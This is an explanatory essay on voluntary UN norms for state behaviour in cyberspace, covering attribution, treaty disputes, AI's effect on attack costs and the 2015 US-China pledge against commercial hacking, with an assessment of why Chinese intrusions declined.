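# Norms for state behaviour in cyberspace when AI lowers the cost of attack

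## What states do to each other's networks, and what a norm is

Governments routinely break into each other's computer networks, in peacetime as well as in war, to steal secrets, to prepare for a possible conflict and, less often, to shut something down. Since 1998 they have also negotiated over what should be allowed, mostly at the United Nations, and nearly everything they have agreed is voluntary. The underlying question is whether rival states can bind themselves not to use a means of attack that is cheap, hidden and deniable. It has become more pressing now that AI models can find and exploit software flaws largely on their own.

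### How an intrusion works

Many intrusions begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner never intended. An exploit is a working method of abusing the flaw. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. In mid-2025 Microsoft reported that Chinese state-linked groups, among others, had used a zero-day in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. According to *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a set of expert commentaries from the British defence institute RUSI, the campaign reportedly reached hundreds of organisations, and the targets included the agency that oversees American nuclear weapons.

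The exploit gives the intruder access, as a stolen password can. Once inside, the intruder maps the network, works out what each machine does, and arranges a way back in. The effect comes last, and may be copying files, wiping disks, or sending a command to industrial equipment.

A crude cyberattack needs little preparation, but Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that damaging a particular power station takes a great deal. The attackers usually have to break into the target beforehand, study it, tailor their code to it, and sometimes test that code on a replica. The finished code is hard to reuse against another target. A state can build a missile at home and choose its target later, but it has to develop a tailored cyber weapon partly inside the other side's network. So a government that merely wants the option of such an attack in a future crisis has to break in well ahead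 of time.

### One way in, three uses

Espionage means using access to read and copy data. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in peacetime to be able to disrupt it later. Disruption means using access to stop, damage or destroy a system. The best-known case is the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, and the 2015 blackout in Ukraine is another.

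All three can look the same until the moment of disruption. Someone with an administrator's rights on a water utility's control network can read the pump schedules on Monday and stop the pumps on Tuesday, with the same password. Brown (2015) writes that espionage and warfighting online can be "indistinguishable until the denouement". Stolen data may be reconnaissance for an attack, Brown points out, and access gained purely for spying may later give somebody the idea of an attack. The scale of an intrusion doesn't help to tell them apart either, since spies and soldiers both gain from getting into as many systems as possible.

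Buchanan points out that states also break into networks for defensive reasons. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, describe how the agency got into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions and found their past victims, future targets and tools. That information is useful for defence, but the Chinese side could not know that the Americans intended only defence. Destructive attacks on the oil company Aramco, on Sony and on the Sands casino company required no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

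A government that finds an intruder in its network therefore has to guess. Buchanan expects the guess to depend on how much it trusts the intruding state, how important the network is, and how threatening it finds intrusions in general. It may dismiss the intrusion as contingency planning, or decide that an attack is imminent and try to strike first. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look like threats to its neighbours. Buchanan infers the danger of a first strike from states' incentives, and the essay gives no case of a state that actually struck first after misreading an intrusion.

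Accidents make the guessing harder. In an interview with Defense One (2017), Buchanan recalled the day in 2012 when Syria lost its internet connection. According to Snowden, somebody attempting espionage accidentally caused the outage. If that is right, an operation meant to go unnoticed had the effect of a large attack.

The ambiguity also lets governments describe the same act differently depending on who did it. Schneier (2014), in *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack*, recalled that Americans called Chinese break-ins "cyberattacks" but, after Snowden revealed that the NSA did the same, described the agency's work as intelligence gathering. The argument had changed little by February 2025, when the United States condemned China at a UN session for pre-positioning in critical infrastructure, the systems such as power and water whose failure endangers the public. China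 replied by asking whether the United States could assure the world that it had never done the same.

Whether an intrusion is classed as espionage or pre-positioning matters because lawyers have generally considered espionage unregulated by international law. A rule that banned pre-positioning but did not cover espionage would depend on a distinction that the victim's own technicians often cannot make.

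### Finding out who did it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and which state, if any, is responsible for it. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution, and a government can succeed at one but fail at another.

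Technical attribution is the forensic investigation of an operation's origin, methods and infrastructure. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine from which the activity came, the person at the keyboard, and the adversary ultimately responsible. Intruders try to hide the links between these by routing traffic through hijacked computers in third countries, using proxies and encryption, and planting clues that point to somebody else. Kastelic (2022), in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, warns that the investigation can be lengthy and that politicians may name a culprit before it ends. Spáčil (2024), in *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, finds that investigators can do significantly more than they once could, because technology has improved and defenders share what they know about attackers. Some cyberattacks can be traced to a machine,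 but linking that machine to a government takes longer.

Political attribution is a decision to accuse, and officials must choose whether to do so publicly or privately, alone or with allies, and how much evidence to show. Publishing details helps other potential victims fix the same weakness, but it also shows the intruder how investigators detected the operation. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 public accusations by four governments: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Governments do not agree that an accuser owes anyone an explanation. Canada holds that states have no obligation to publish the basis for an attribution, in a statement collected by CCDCOE, a cyber-defence research centre in Estonia. A United Nations group of government experts agreed in 2021 that accusations "should be substantiated",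 which falls short of a duty.

Legal attribution determines whether an act counts as a state's own under the international law of state responsibility. It has greater consequences than a public accusation because it can allow the injured state to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the damage. Kastelic writes that countermeasures may not involve force and must be proportionate to the original wrong and reversible as far as possible. Chen and colleagues stress that an accusation based only on intelligence or politics cannot justify them.

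A state is responsible for an operation that a military officer or an intelligence agency carried out in an official capacity, even if the officer exceeded orders. Responsibility is harder to establish when the state uses proxies. The International Court of Justice, in a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, required that a state have "effective control" of such a group's conduct. The war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control", which requires only that the state support an organised armed group and help to plan its activities. Some scholars think the looser test suits hacking better. Chen and colleagues consider it premature to call it the law for cyber operations, and note that many hacker collectives are too loosely organised to meet it. Sheltering hackers, paying them or giving them tools is not enough for attribution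 under the existing rule on direction and control, so a government that wants deniability can work out roughly how much distance to keep from them.

There is no agreed standard of proof either. The prevailing view is that a harsher response requires stronger evidence. The Chinese and European members of the group disagreed about how this applies outside a courtroom. The Chinese lawyers want a state to meet some threshold of evidence before it acts on its own judgement. The Europeans find no such threshold in existing law, but think a state acts at its own risk, because it may itself have broken the law if it retaliates against the wrong country. Either way, a careful government needs time for the legal work, which it may not have in a crisis.

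### What international law already covers

International law binds states even if they have signed no agreement about computers, and all UN members accept that it applies online. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), from a working group open to every member, they reaffirmed that their use of digital technology is subject to the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force and to the rule against intervening in another state's internal affairs. They also agreed that an operation too mild to count as force may still violate a state's sovereignty or the rule against intervention. In armed conflict, international humanitarian law also applies, including the requirements to distinguish civilian from military targets and to keep harm proportionate.

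The agreed text leaves open how these rules apply in some cases, such as whether code sitting idle in a power grid violates sovereignty. Even naming a body of law can be contentious. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* recounts how Russia, China, Cuba and several other states objected in 2016–2017 to the words "international humanitarian law" in a draft report. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that had published a position on international law in cyberspace by October 2026.

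*International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) traces how the disagreement hardened into two camps over the working group's sessions. The European Union, Japan, Australia and others think existing law is sufficient and states should concentrate on applying it. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others want new binding rules to fill what they see as gaps. Brazil and the Philippines consider the two approaches compatible, since work on the existing rules could lead to new ones.

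### Norms, confidence-building measures and treaties

Governments that want to restrain each other further can choose between instruments that differ in how strongly they bind. The least binding, and the most used at the UN, is the norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave that is voluntary and has no legal force. UN members have endorsed eleven norms, including one against damaging critical infrastructure. Norms give states a standard by which to judge each other's conduct. UN members have stated in their reports that norms cannot forbid what the law allows and do not change existing legal rights and duties.

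When a state breaks a norm, other states can point it out, and France and Czechia have both cited norms when accusing another state of hacking. They can also respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, but they can take countermeasures only if the same conduct also broke international law. Kastelic (2026) notes in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* that scholars seriously dispute whether a damaged reputation changes what a government does next. The norms may appeal to states partly because breaking them has limited consequences. Kastelic found no state on record as explicitly opposing the eleven norms, although some doubted their effectiveness or legitimacy.

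A confidence-building measure is a practical step that lowers the risk of one state misreading another. The modern form dates from the Cold War, when it dealt with military matters. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) describes the main cyber example, a global directory of officials whom other governments can contact about an incident. When the directory opened on 9 May 2024, 92 states had named a contact. The UN secretariat tests it by emailing a "ping" to each contact and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours.

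That is a modest request, and a state that ignores the email breaks no obligation. But the directory helps with the guessing problem, because a government that has found an intruder can at least ask somebody about it before it reacts. The person who answers may lie or not know, and the directory places no limit on what states do inside each other's networks.

A treaty creates legal obligations between the states that join it, and it can prohibit things that the law would otherwise permit. Breaking it is a wrongful act. The injured state may demand that the offender stop and repair the harm, and it may take countermeasures. Some treaties add inspectors, or a body to which members can bring complaints. Enforcing a treaty depends on being able to show that a breach took place. This requires verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Verification examines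 a known party, possibly before any harm has occurred, whereas attribution starts from an incident and looks for the party behind it.

Król, in *Look Toward Norms, Not Treaties, to Regulate Digital Weapons*, doubts that verification can work for digital weapons. Nuclear arms control relied on each side being able to count the other's weapons, partly by satellite. A digital weapon works only while it is hidden, because a target that learns of the flaw it exploits will repair it. It also needs no factory that an inspector could visit. Król also thinks that proof of an attack's origin would rarely satisfy an international tribunal. For these reasons, Król recommends building a norm modelled on the taboo against chemical weapons.

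The example is awkward because that taboo also has a treaty and an inspectorate behind it. The argument about counting is strongest against limits on what states may possess. A promise about conduct, such as leaving hospital networks alone, does not require counting anyone's tools. The hospital will know when its systems fail, though proving who was responsible is difficult. Pre-positioning is harder to police than either possession or conduct of this kind, because nothing has failed yet, and any traces the victim finds seldom prove what the intruder meant to do.

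## The eleven voluntary norms agreed at the United Nations

The UN's eleven norms began with Russia's 1998 proposal for a binding treaty on what it calls international information security. Other governments would not agree to a treaty, but the General Assembly passed a resolution expressing concern that digital technology could undermine international stability.

### From the first expert group to a permanent forum

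Russia next proposed a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, a UN format in which a limited number of governments each appoint an expert and the group issues a report only if all of them agree. James Lewis, who was a consultant to the 2015 group, tells the history in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026). The first group met in 2004 and failed because of American opposition. The second, in 2010, agreed on little more than a list of subjects to work on: norms, confidence-building measures and, because the South African expert insisted, help for countries with weak defences. In 2013 a third group agreed that international law applies to what states do online.

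The fourth group had experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, and in June 2015 they agreed on the eleven norms. The General Assembly welcomed their report without a vote and, as Kastelic recounts, called on all members to be guided by it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States got the norms it wanted on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams.

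The next group broke up in 2017 without a report, in a dispute over whether to name international humanitarian law. According to Lewis, Russia and China had already argued in 2015 that naming this law would legitimise conflict in cyberspace, which they said should be a "zone of peace". The 2015 experts avoided the objection by listing the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without mentioning that all four come from the law of armed conflict.

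The process then split in two. A sixth expert group, of 25 states, worked from 2019 to 2021 alongside an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), which Russia had proposed and every UN member could join. Both groups agreed reports in 2021 that reaffirmed the 2015 norms. The experts added several paragraphs of guidance on each norm. They also noted that states might one day draw up binding obligations "if appropriate", but this did not commit any state to do so.

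A second OEWG ran from 2021 to July 2025. By Kastelic's count, delegations spoke about rules and norms more than 800 times in its eleven sessions, but the list of norms did not change. The group created the directory of contacts and agreed on a successor with no end date, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Lewis regards the 2015 agreement as the high point of the effort.

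### The text of the norms

The table below restates in plain words the norms from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The letters are the ones diplomats use, but the grouping is not in the original.

| Type | Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | (c) | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for cyber operations that break international law |
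| Refrain | (f) | Not carry out or knowingly support operations that break international law and deliberately damage critical infrastructure or impair its services |
| Refrain | (k) | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with cyber incidents, and not use their own teams for attacks |
| Cooperate | (a) | Work together on measures that make digital technology more secure and prevent harmful practices |
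| Cooperate | (b) | Weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including its context, its effects and the difficulty of attribution |
| Cooperate | (d) | Exchange information and help each other to prosecute criminal and terrorist uses |
| Cooperate | (h) | Answer reasonable requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and curb such attacks from their own territory |
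| Cooperate | (j) | Encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share the remedies |
| Protect | (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| Protect | (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| Protect | (i) | Take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain trustworthy, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions |

Norm (f) is narrower than the version the White House proposed in October 2014, which opposed any activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. James Van de Velde, an American critic of the norms, quotes that proposal in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*. The version agreed in 2015 covers only activity by a state that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". A government can therefore say that the norm does not apply to an operation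 it considers lawful, for instance because a power station is a military target in a war. The norm also covers only damage and impairment. An intruder who has gained access to a power grid and is waiting has caused neither, so a state can pre-position and still claim to comply.

States have not agreed on a list of critical infrastructure, and each decides for itself what counts. The 2021 experts mentioned health care, energy, water, finance and elections, among others, but only as examples. The 2015 report suggests that states voluntarily tell each other which categories they consider critical.

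### How one norm is meant to work

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) gives its most concrete guidance on norm (c), which covers the use of a state's territory. If someone attacks a hospital in one country through rented servers in another, the hospital's government should notify the government of the country where the servers are. That government should acknowledge the message, which does not mean that it accepts the claim. It should then take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end the activity and help establish whether anyone has broken international law.

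A government that lacks the skills to do this may ask other states or companies for help, and those helping should not use the opportunity to attack it or anyone else. States are not expected to monitor everything that happens on their networks. An attack coming from a country's territory does not in itself make that country responsible.

These steps would help when both governments want the attack to stop, but they put little pressure on a government that doesn't. Such a government can wait for a notification, acknowledge it, and reply that it looked and found nothing. States also disagree about whether the duty is voluntary. Kastelic lists the Netherlands and Iran among those that consider it a legal obligation, while Israel treats it as an expectation.

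### Why Russia wants a treaty and the United States does not

Russia still wants a binding agreement. It proposed an international code of conduct with China and four Central Asian states, which the 2015 experts only "noted". During the second OEWG it submitted the outline of a UN convention on international information security, co-sponsored by Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela. The convention would legally require states to substantiate accusations, which they are now only expected to do. Much of the evidence behind an attribution is secret, so this rule would favour the accused.

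In the working group, Russia argued that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace and that their voluntary status benefits only the states with the most advanced capabilities. Cuba and Nicaragua also doubted that the norms can keep up with the technology. Iran and Cuba questioned the norms' legitimacy, arguing that the 2015 group that wrote them was not inclusive enough. Kastelic answers that the whole General Assembly welcomed the norms and later repeated its call to follow them.

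The United States, Canada, Germany, Estonia and Poland replied that the problem is a lack of compliance with existing rules. Lewis gives further reasons for Western resistance to a treaty: the technology is still changing quickly, nobody has an acceptable way to verify compliance, and Washington distrusts the idea because it comes from Moscow. Lewis thinks that Russia originally wanted to restrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind, and that it would use a treaty to restrict speech. Russia's own proposals lend some support to the suspicion about speech, since one would have had states refrain from using "mass media and transnational media companies" for hostile information campaigns.

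The Western argument about compliance is weaker than it sounds, because a treaty might improve compliance by allowing victims of a breach to respond with countermeasures. But Russia's outline would make it harder to accuse anyone without making it easier to find out who was responsible. The preference for norms is also partly self-interested, since Lewis judges that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations.

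China, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Singapore have argued that governments can carry out the existing norms and develop new ones at the same time, and the working group's 2022 report adopted that position. The debate continued, and at the July 2026 plenary the Russian delegation again emphasised the need for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian association for information security.

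### What the negotiators left out

The norms do not cover espionage, although it is much of what states do to each other's networks. Lewis writes that UN negotiations routinely exclude it because it is politically too difficult, and that they have dealt with offensive operations only in general terms. Some Western governments did not mind the impasse over the law of war, because it left them free to act. The confidence-building measures have a similar gap. Cold War agreements included numerical ceilings, geographic limits and advance notice of military movements, but nobody has worked out how to apply these to operations that depend on secrecy and surprise.

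Lewis attributes the lack of ambition to a lack of fear. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and led them into decades of arms control talks. No cyberattack has frightened governments nearly as much.

The procedure also favours modest texts. The Global Mechanism takes all its decisions by consensus, so any member can keep a sentence out. Its chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, confirmed the consensus rule in March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. In 2025 the negotiators deleted a draft paragraph that suggested states are responsible for proxies operating from their territory. The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda* cites this as an example of China sidelining proposals for greater accountability. The delegates also argued at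 length about attribution and human rights, but the final report does not record those discussions. They could not finish a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, so they "took note" of the draft and passed it to the next forum.

One benefit of unanimity is that no government can say others imposed the norms on it. The working groups had to produce a text before their mandates ran out, and EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* credits that deadline pressure with producing their results. A permanent forum can always postpone a disagreement until the following year.

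Outsiders have had little influence on any of this. Lewis recalls a dinner in 2013, organised by an American technology company, at which the host asked the negotiators whether any wished to speak, and none did. Companies and researchers now take part in some meetings, but a single government can still block an organisation's accreditation without explaining why.

### The treaty that did pass

The UN has one binding agreement in this field, the Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It also began as a Russian proposal. States negotiated it separately because the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, not the Assembly's disarmament committee, handles crime.

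Devanny (2025) recalls in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning predicted this difference in 2001. She expected states to find it easier to agree on fighting cybercrime than on how they themselves should behave. A crime treaty mainly covers what private individuals do and helps police forces work together. A treaty on state hacking would limit the armed forces and intelligence agencies of the governments that sign it. The two overlap where a government shelters criminals. Devanny is pessimistic about such cases, writing that Russia's reputation seems to have suffered little from harbouring cybercriminals.

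### What states said about AI in July 2026

In the plenary's debate on threats, delegations described AI as a "force multiplier". France, Japan and Brazil were among those that raised it. Speakers said that AI automates the discovery of vulnerabilities, speeds up attacks, makes convincing phishing messages and deepfakes possible on a large scale, and lets in attackers with fewer resources, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, produced with AI tools and then checked. Delegations also asked the forum not to duplicate the UN's other discussions of AI, which may limit how much of the subject it takes on.

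In the second OEWG, South Africa suggested a new norm against AI-powered cyber operations and attacks on AI systems, and Bangladesh wanted the AI built into states' networks to be transparent, accountable and unbiased. States did not reach consensus on either proposal. Lewis thinks the 2015 norms need a technology "refresh" because they do not address AI or cloud computing.

Much of the list applies whatever tool a state uses. A state that damages a water system breaks norm (f) whether or not it used an AI model. Norm (i), under which states should try to stop the spread of malicious tools, is harder to apply. A general-purpose model that finds software flaws is also useful for repairing them, so its maker can reasonably deny that it is malicious. China proposed that all countries explicitly commit to the non-proliferation of offensive cyber technology, which would go further than norm (i)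 but face the same difficulty.

The Global Mechanism's two thematic groups will probably do any detailed work on AI. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* explains that states created them because long speeches in the working group's plenaries had left little time for technical questions. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the one on building countries' capacities. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those unhappy that the chair had chosen the leaders.

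By 6 December 2026 neither group had met. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their first meetings for 7–11 December. The chair had already proposed a topic, started a pool of experts and, in mid-November, circulated guiding questions.

### Whether anyone carries the norms out

Few governments have publicly explained how they apply the norms. In *A UN Effect?*, a study for the think tank Interface, Pawlak (2026) names Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom as having published statements that link their own measures to particular norms. Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers to UNIDIR's survey on the subject. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a checklist in February 2025, and the African Union is working on guidelines.

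Pawlak reviewed the European Union's laws, policies and institutions norm by norm and identified 55 measures that support the norms. One EU law, for example, requires each member state to have at least one team for handling cyber incidents, and requires important organisations in 18 sectors to report serious incidents. This gives governments more of the information they should consider under norm (b). The EU has done the most work on protecting critical infrastructure. It has implemented the norms that require action more quickly than those that require restraint.

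Pawlak's count of 55 does not show that the UN norms changed European policy. Pawlak counts a measure if it fits a norm's aims, whatever the reason for adopting it, and finds that EU documents rarely present such measures as contributions to the UN framework. The EU had its own reasons to protect its power stations and hospitals. Governments that helped write the norms may also have based them on what they were already doing, which Pawlak calls "alignment". Restraint is harder to document than a public measure such as a law that sets up an incident team, because a decision not to break into a foreign power grid usually leaves no trace that researchers can find.

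### The charge that the norms are empty

Devanny thinks the norms are at best obvious and at worst broken so often that they discredit the process. Cybercrime has grown since states agreed not to let criminals use their territory, and pre-positioning in infrastructure also appears to have worsened. Devanny also questions whom the norms commit, since diplomats negotiate them but armies and intelligence services do the hacking. Those services may defend their interests within government or keep hacking despite the norms.

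Van de Velde objects that the norms do harm. He argues that rules at sea and in the air work because states can watch each other, whereas cyber operations are hidden. In his view, a law-abiding United States would keep a promise to leave infrastructure alone, while Russia would break it in secret. Even if the Americans discovered a breach, they might say nothing, to avoid revealing how they had found it. And because the tools for spying and attacking are similar, a strict reading of the norm could hamper American espionage.

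Russia makes nearly the opposite complaint, that voluntary norms favour the states with the best capabilities. The two complaints cannot both be right about who gains. If the norms restrained only one side, one would expect that side to hold back visibly, but Van de Velde gives no example of the United States cancelling an operation because of a norm.

Lewis concedes to critics that states routinely violate each other's sovereignty online, that the norms' chief problem is a lack of accountability, and that an independent inspectorate would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. He defends the norms as a framework for long-term stability. He points to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among exporting countries to limit the spread of missiles. It has no legal force and relies on members sharing intelligence, yet they have seldom broken it. But those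 members, as Lewis says himself, had a common view of the danger, while the UN's membership includes the states that hack each other most.

The international relations scholar Martha Finnemore offered a more modest defence in 2011, comparing norms to the management of a chronic illness. By that standard, a violation does not prove that norms have failed, just as a relapse does not prove that treatment is useless. But it is then hard to say what would prove failure. Defenders can point to laws, incident teams and a directory of contacts, which all help states to protect themselves. They have much less evidence that the three norms meant to restrain states are working.

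Devanny expects more from cooperation between two countries, or within a region, than from the UN. Smaller groups have fewer internal divisions and do not need the consent of every government.

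## The 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking

The agreement between the United States and China is one prominent test of Devanny's hope that two countries can agree on more than the whole UN can. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. Chinese break-ins at American companies became much rarer around that time, but it is doubtful how much the agreement contributed to the decline.

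### What the two presidents promised

In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, including "trade secrets or other confidential business information for commercial advantage". He called this a common understanding. It created no legal obligation, and each government published its own list of the visit's outcomes. The two sides also planned a hotline and a regular high-level dialogue on cybercrime, but they announced no inspections and no procedure for deciding whether a theft had occurred.

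The promise did not cover spying for national security. A Chinese agency that stole a fighter jet's plans for the air force would not break the promise, but one that passed the manufacturer's price lists to a Chinese competitor would. Many stolen files could serve either purpose. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye gave navigation technology as an example and wrote that such a theft is hard to classify without seeing what happens to the data afterwards.

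Because of the word "knowingly", an accuser had to show that the Chinese government was behind the theft or knew about it, in addition to showing that the thieves wanted a commercial advantage. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this and asked only that the Chinese government not sponsor the theft and that it act against private hackers when it learned of them. When a reporter asked whether China would prosecute people who had hacked American businesses, Xi did not answer directly, but said that China would take seriously any information the Americans provided.

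### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

The United States had been pressing China for more than two years before the agreement. In February 2013 a report by Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later acquired, traced years of theft from companies to a unit of the Chinese military. Edward Snowden's leaks a few months later weakened the American position by drawing attention to America's own spying.

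In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with hacking for commercial gain. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By September newspapers were reporting that officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi arrived in the United States the following week.

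Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place after the agreement. At the news conference he said the question was now "are words followed by actions?", and that the United States would use sanctions where it had proof. He stressed that the sanctions targeted individuals and entities, not governments. That suited the offence, since a company that profits from stolen designs usually wants to sell abroad, and sanctions can threaten those sales.

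### What FireEye counted

FireEye's report came out nine months after the pledge. It covered the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye counted a compromise whenever one of these groups remotely entered a victim's network. It found 262 compromises, 182 in American networks and 80 in other countries. The data came from breaches FireEye had investigated, customer networks it monitored, and its own threat intelligence. The company looked at a group's tools, working hours, language settings and choice of victims to link it to China.

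The number of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dropped further in the weeks before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% fall over two years, and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its word. But the pledge had been in place for only about nine months of those two years.

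FireEye's finding that hackers were losing interest in its customers is more believable because the company had little commercial reason to report it. FireEye had more reason to list the public exposure of Chinese operations among the causes, since its own 2013 report was the best-known example.

The count also covers only what FireEye could see, and the company acknowledges that its view varies by region with its customer base. Victims tend to discover intruders late. One group first entered an American software company in December 2012 and was still coming back in early 2016. A tally published in June 2016 will therefore have missed some break-ins from that spring, which makes the very low figures at the end less reliable than the fall in 2014.

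A more basic problem is that FireEye counted break-ins of every kind, including those at government bodies, while the pledge covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. In April and May 2016, three Chinese groups got into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, but FireEye did not see them take anything. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, and another prepared to copy a European consultancy's files about technology used in American military projects. Any of these break-ins could have been spying that the pledge allowed, or preparation for the theft that Xi had just renounced.

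### The evidence that theft resumed

In November 2017 the Justice Department indicted three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, on charges of hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage and private gain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, several security companies, including FireEye, had reported new Chinese attacks on American businesses by late 2018.

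In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the office that handles American trade policy, concluded that the Chinese government had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain commercial information. In November it reported that this was continuing. These findings carry some weight, but the office was also building the legal case for tariffs on Chinese goods, and much of the hacking it described took place before the pledge.

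The 2018 indictments are also uneven evidence that China broke the agreement. In October prosecutors charged officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and hackers working for them with stealing jet-engine designs. The hacking in that case ended in May 2015, so it cannot have breached an agreement made that September. A second indictment, in December, is stronger evidence because it accused two men of working with the same ministry to steal from technology companies until 2018, partly by breaking into firms that manage other companies' computer systems.

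In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the two presidents made it (Reuters, *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*).

### Why the break-ins became rarer

There are at least five explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

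| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge itself | Commercial theft drops after September 2015 while security spying continues | Break-ins by starting date and by the use made of the stolen data |
| Earlier American pressure | Theft drops from May 2014, mainly in the United States | Monthly figures for American and other victims separately |
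| Reorganisation of the military | The military's hackers go quiet and the civilian service's do not | Figures by the agency behind each group |
| Xi's anti-corruption campaign | Officers stop stealing for private buyers, whatever the victim's country | Who ordered each theft and who paid for it |
| Stealthier methods | Discoveries fall but losses do not | Break-ins from 2014–2016 that victims found years later |

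The decline began more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. The pledge may have prolonged the decline, but nobody knows how much hacking there would have been in 2016 without it.

American pressure fits the dates better, since the first indictment came in May 2014 and the decline began around the middle of that year. But one coincidence of timing is weak evidence, and FireEye's report gives no separate monthly figures for the United States. Some groups seem to have changed targets. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters about a flurry of spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea since late 2015. One group that had been attacking the American energy sector now concentrated on government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Fear of American sanctions could explain this shift, but so could the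 Chinese government's growing worry about its neighbours.

FireEye attributes much of the decline to Xi's changes at home, and American intelligence officials largely agreed, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016). Xi was centralising control of the military's hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which could include officers who stole secrets to sell. The timing fits neither explanation well. The main reorganisation came on 31 December 2015, a year and a half after the decline began, although Xi had created smaller coordinating bodies in 2014. The anti-corruption drive was well under way by January 2013, more than a year before the April 2014 figure of over 70, so it would have taken more than a year to affect the hackers.

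Later events make reorganisation a more plausible explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that much of the industrial spying moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, and that the attacks became more targeted and more skilful. If attacks fell while one agency handed the work to another and then recovered, the record would look much like that of 2014 to 2018. The Council also argues that the right measure is the damage to American economic interests, not the number of attacks. One theft of a valuable design can do more damage than fifty failed searches through a company's email.

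The December 2018 indictment supports the idea that the hackers became stealthier. Prosecutors said the campaign against computer-management firms began in about 2014, when FireEye's figures started to fall. Breaking into one such firm can give hackers access to the networks of many clients, who may never notice. But better concealment is unlikely to explain the whole decline. FireEye saw no coordinated change in tactics, and one group kept using the same tools against chemical companies for two years.

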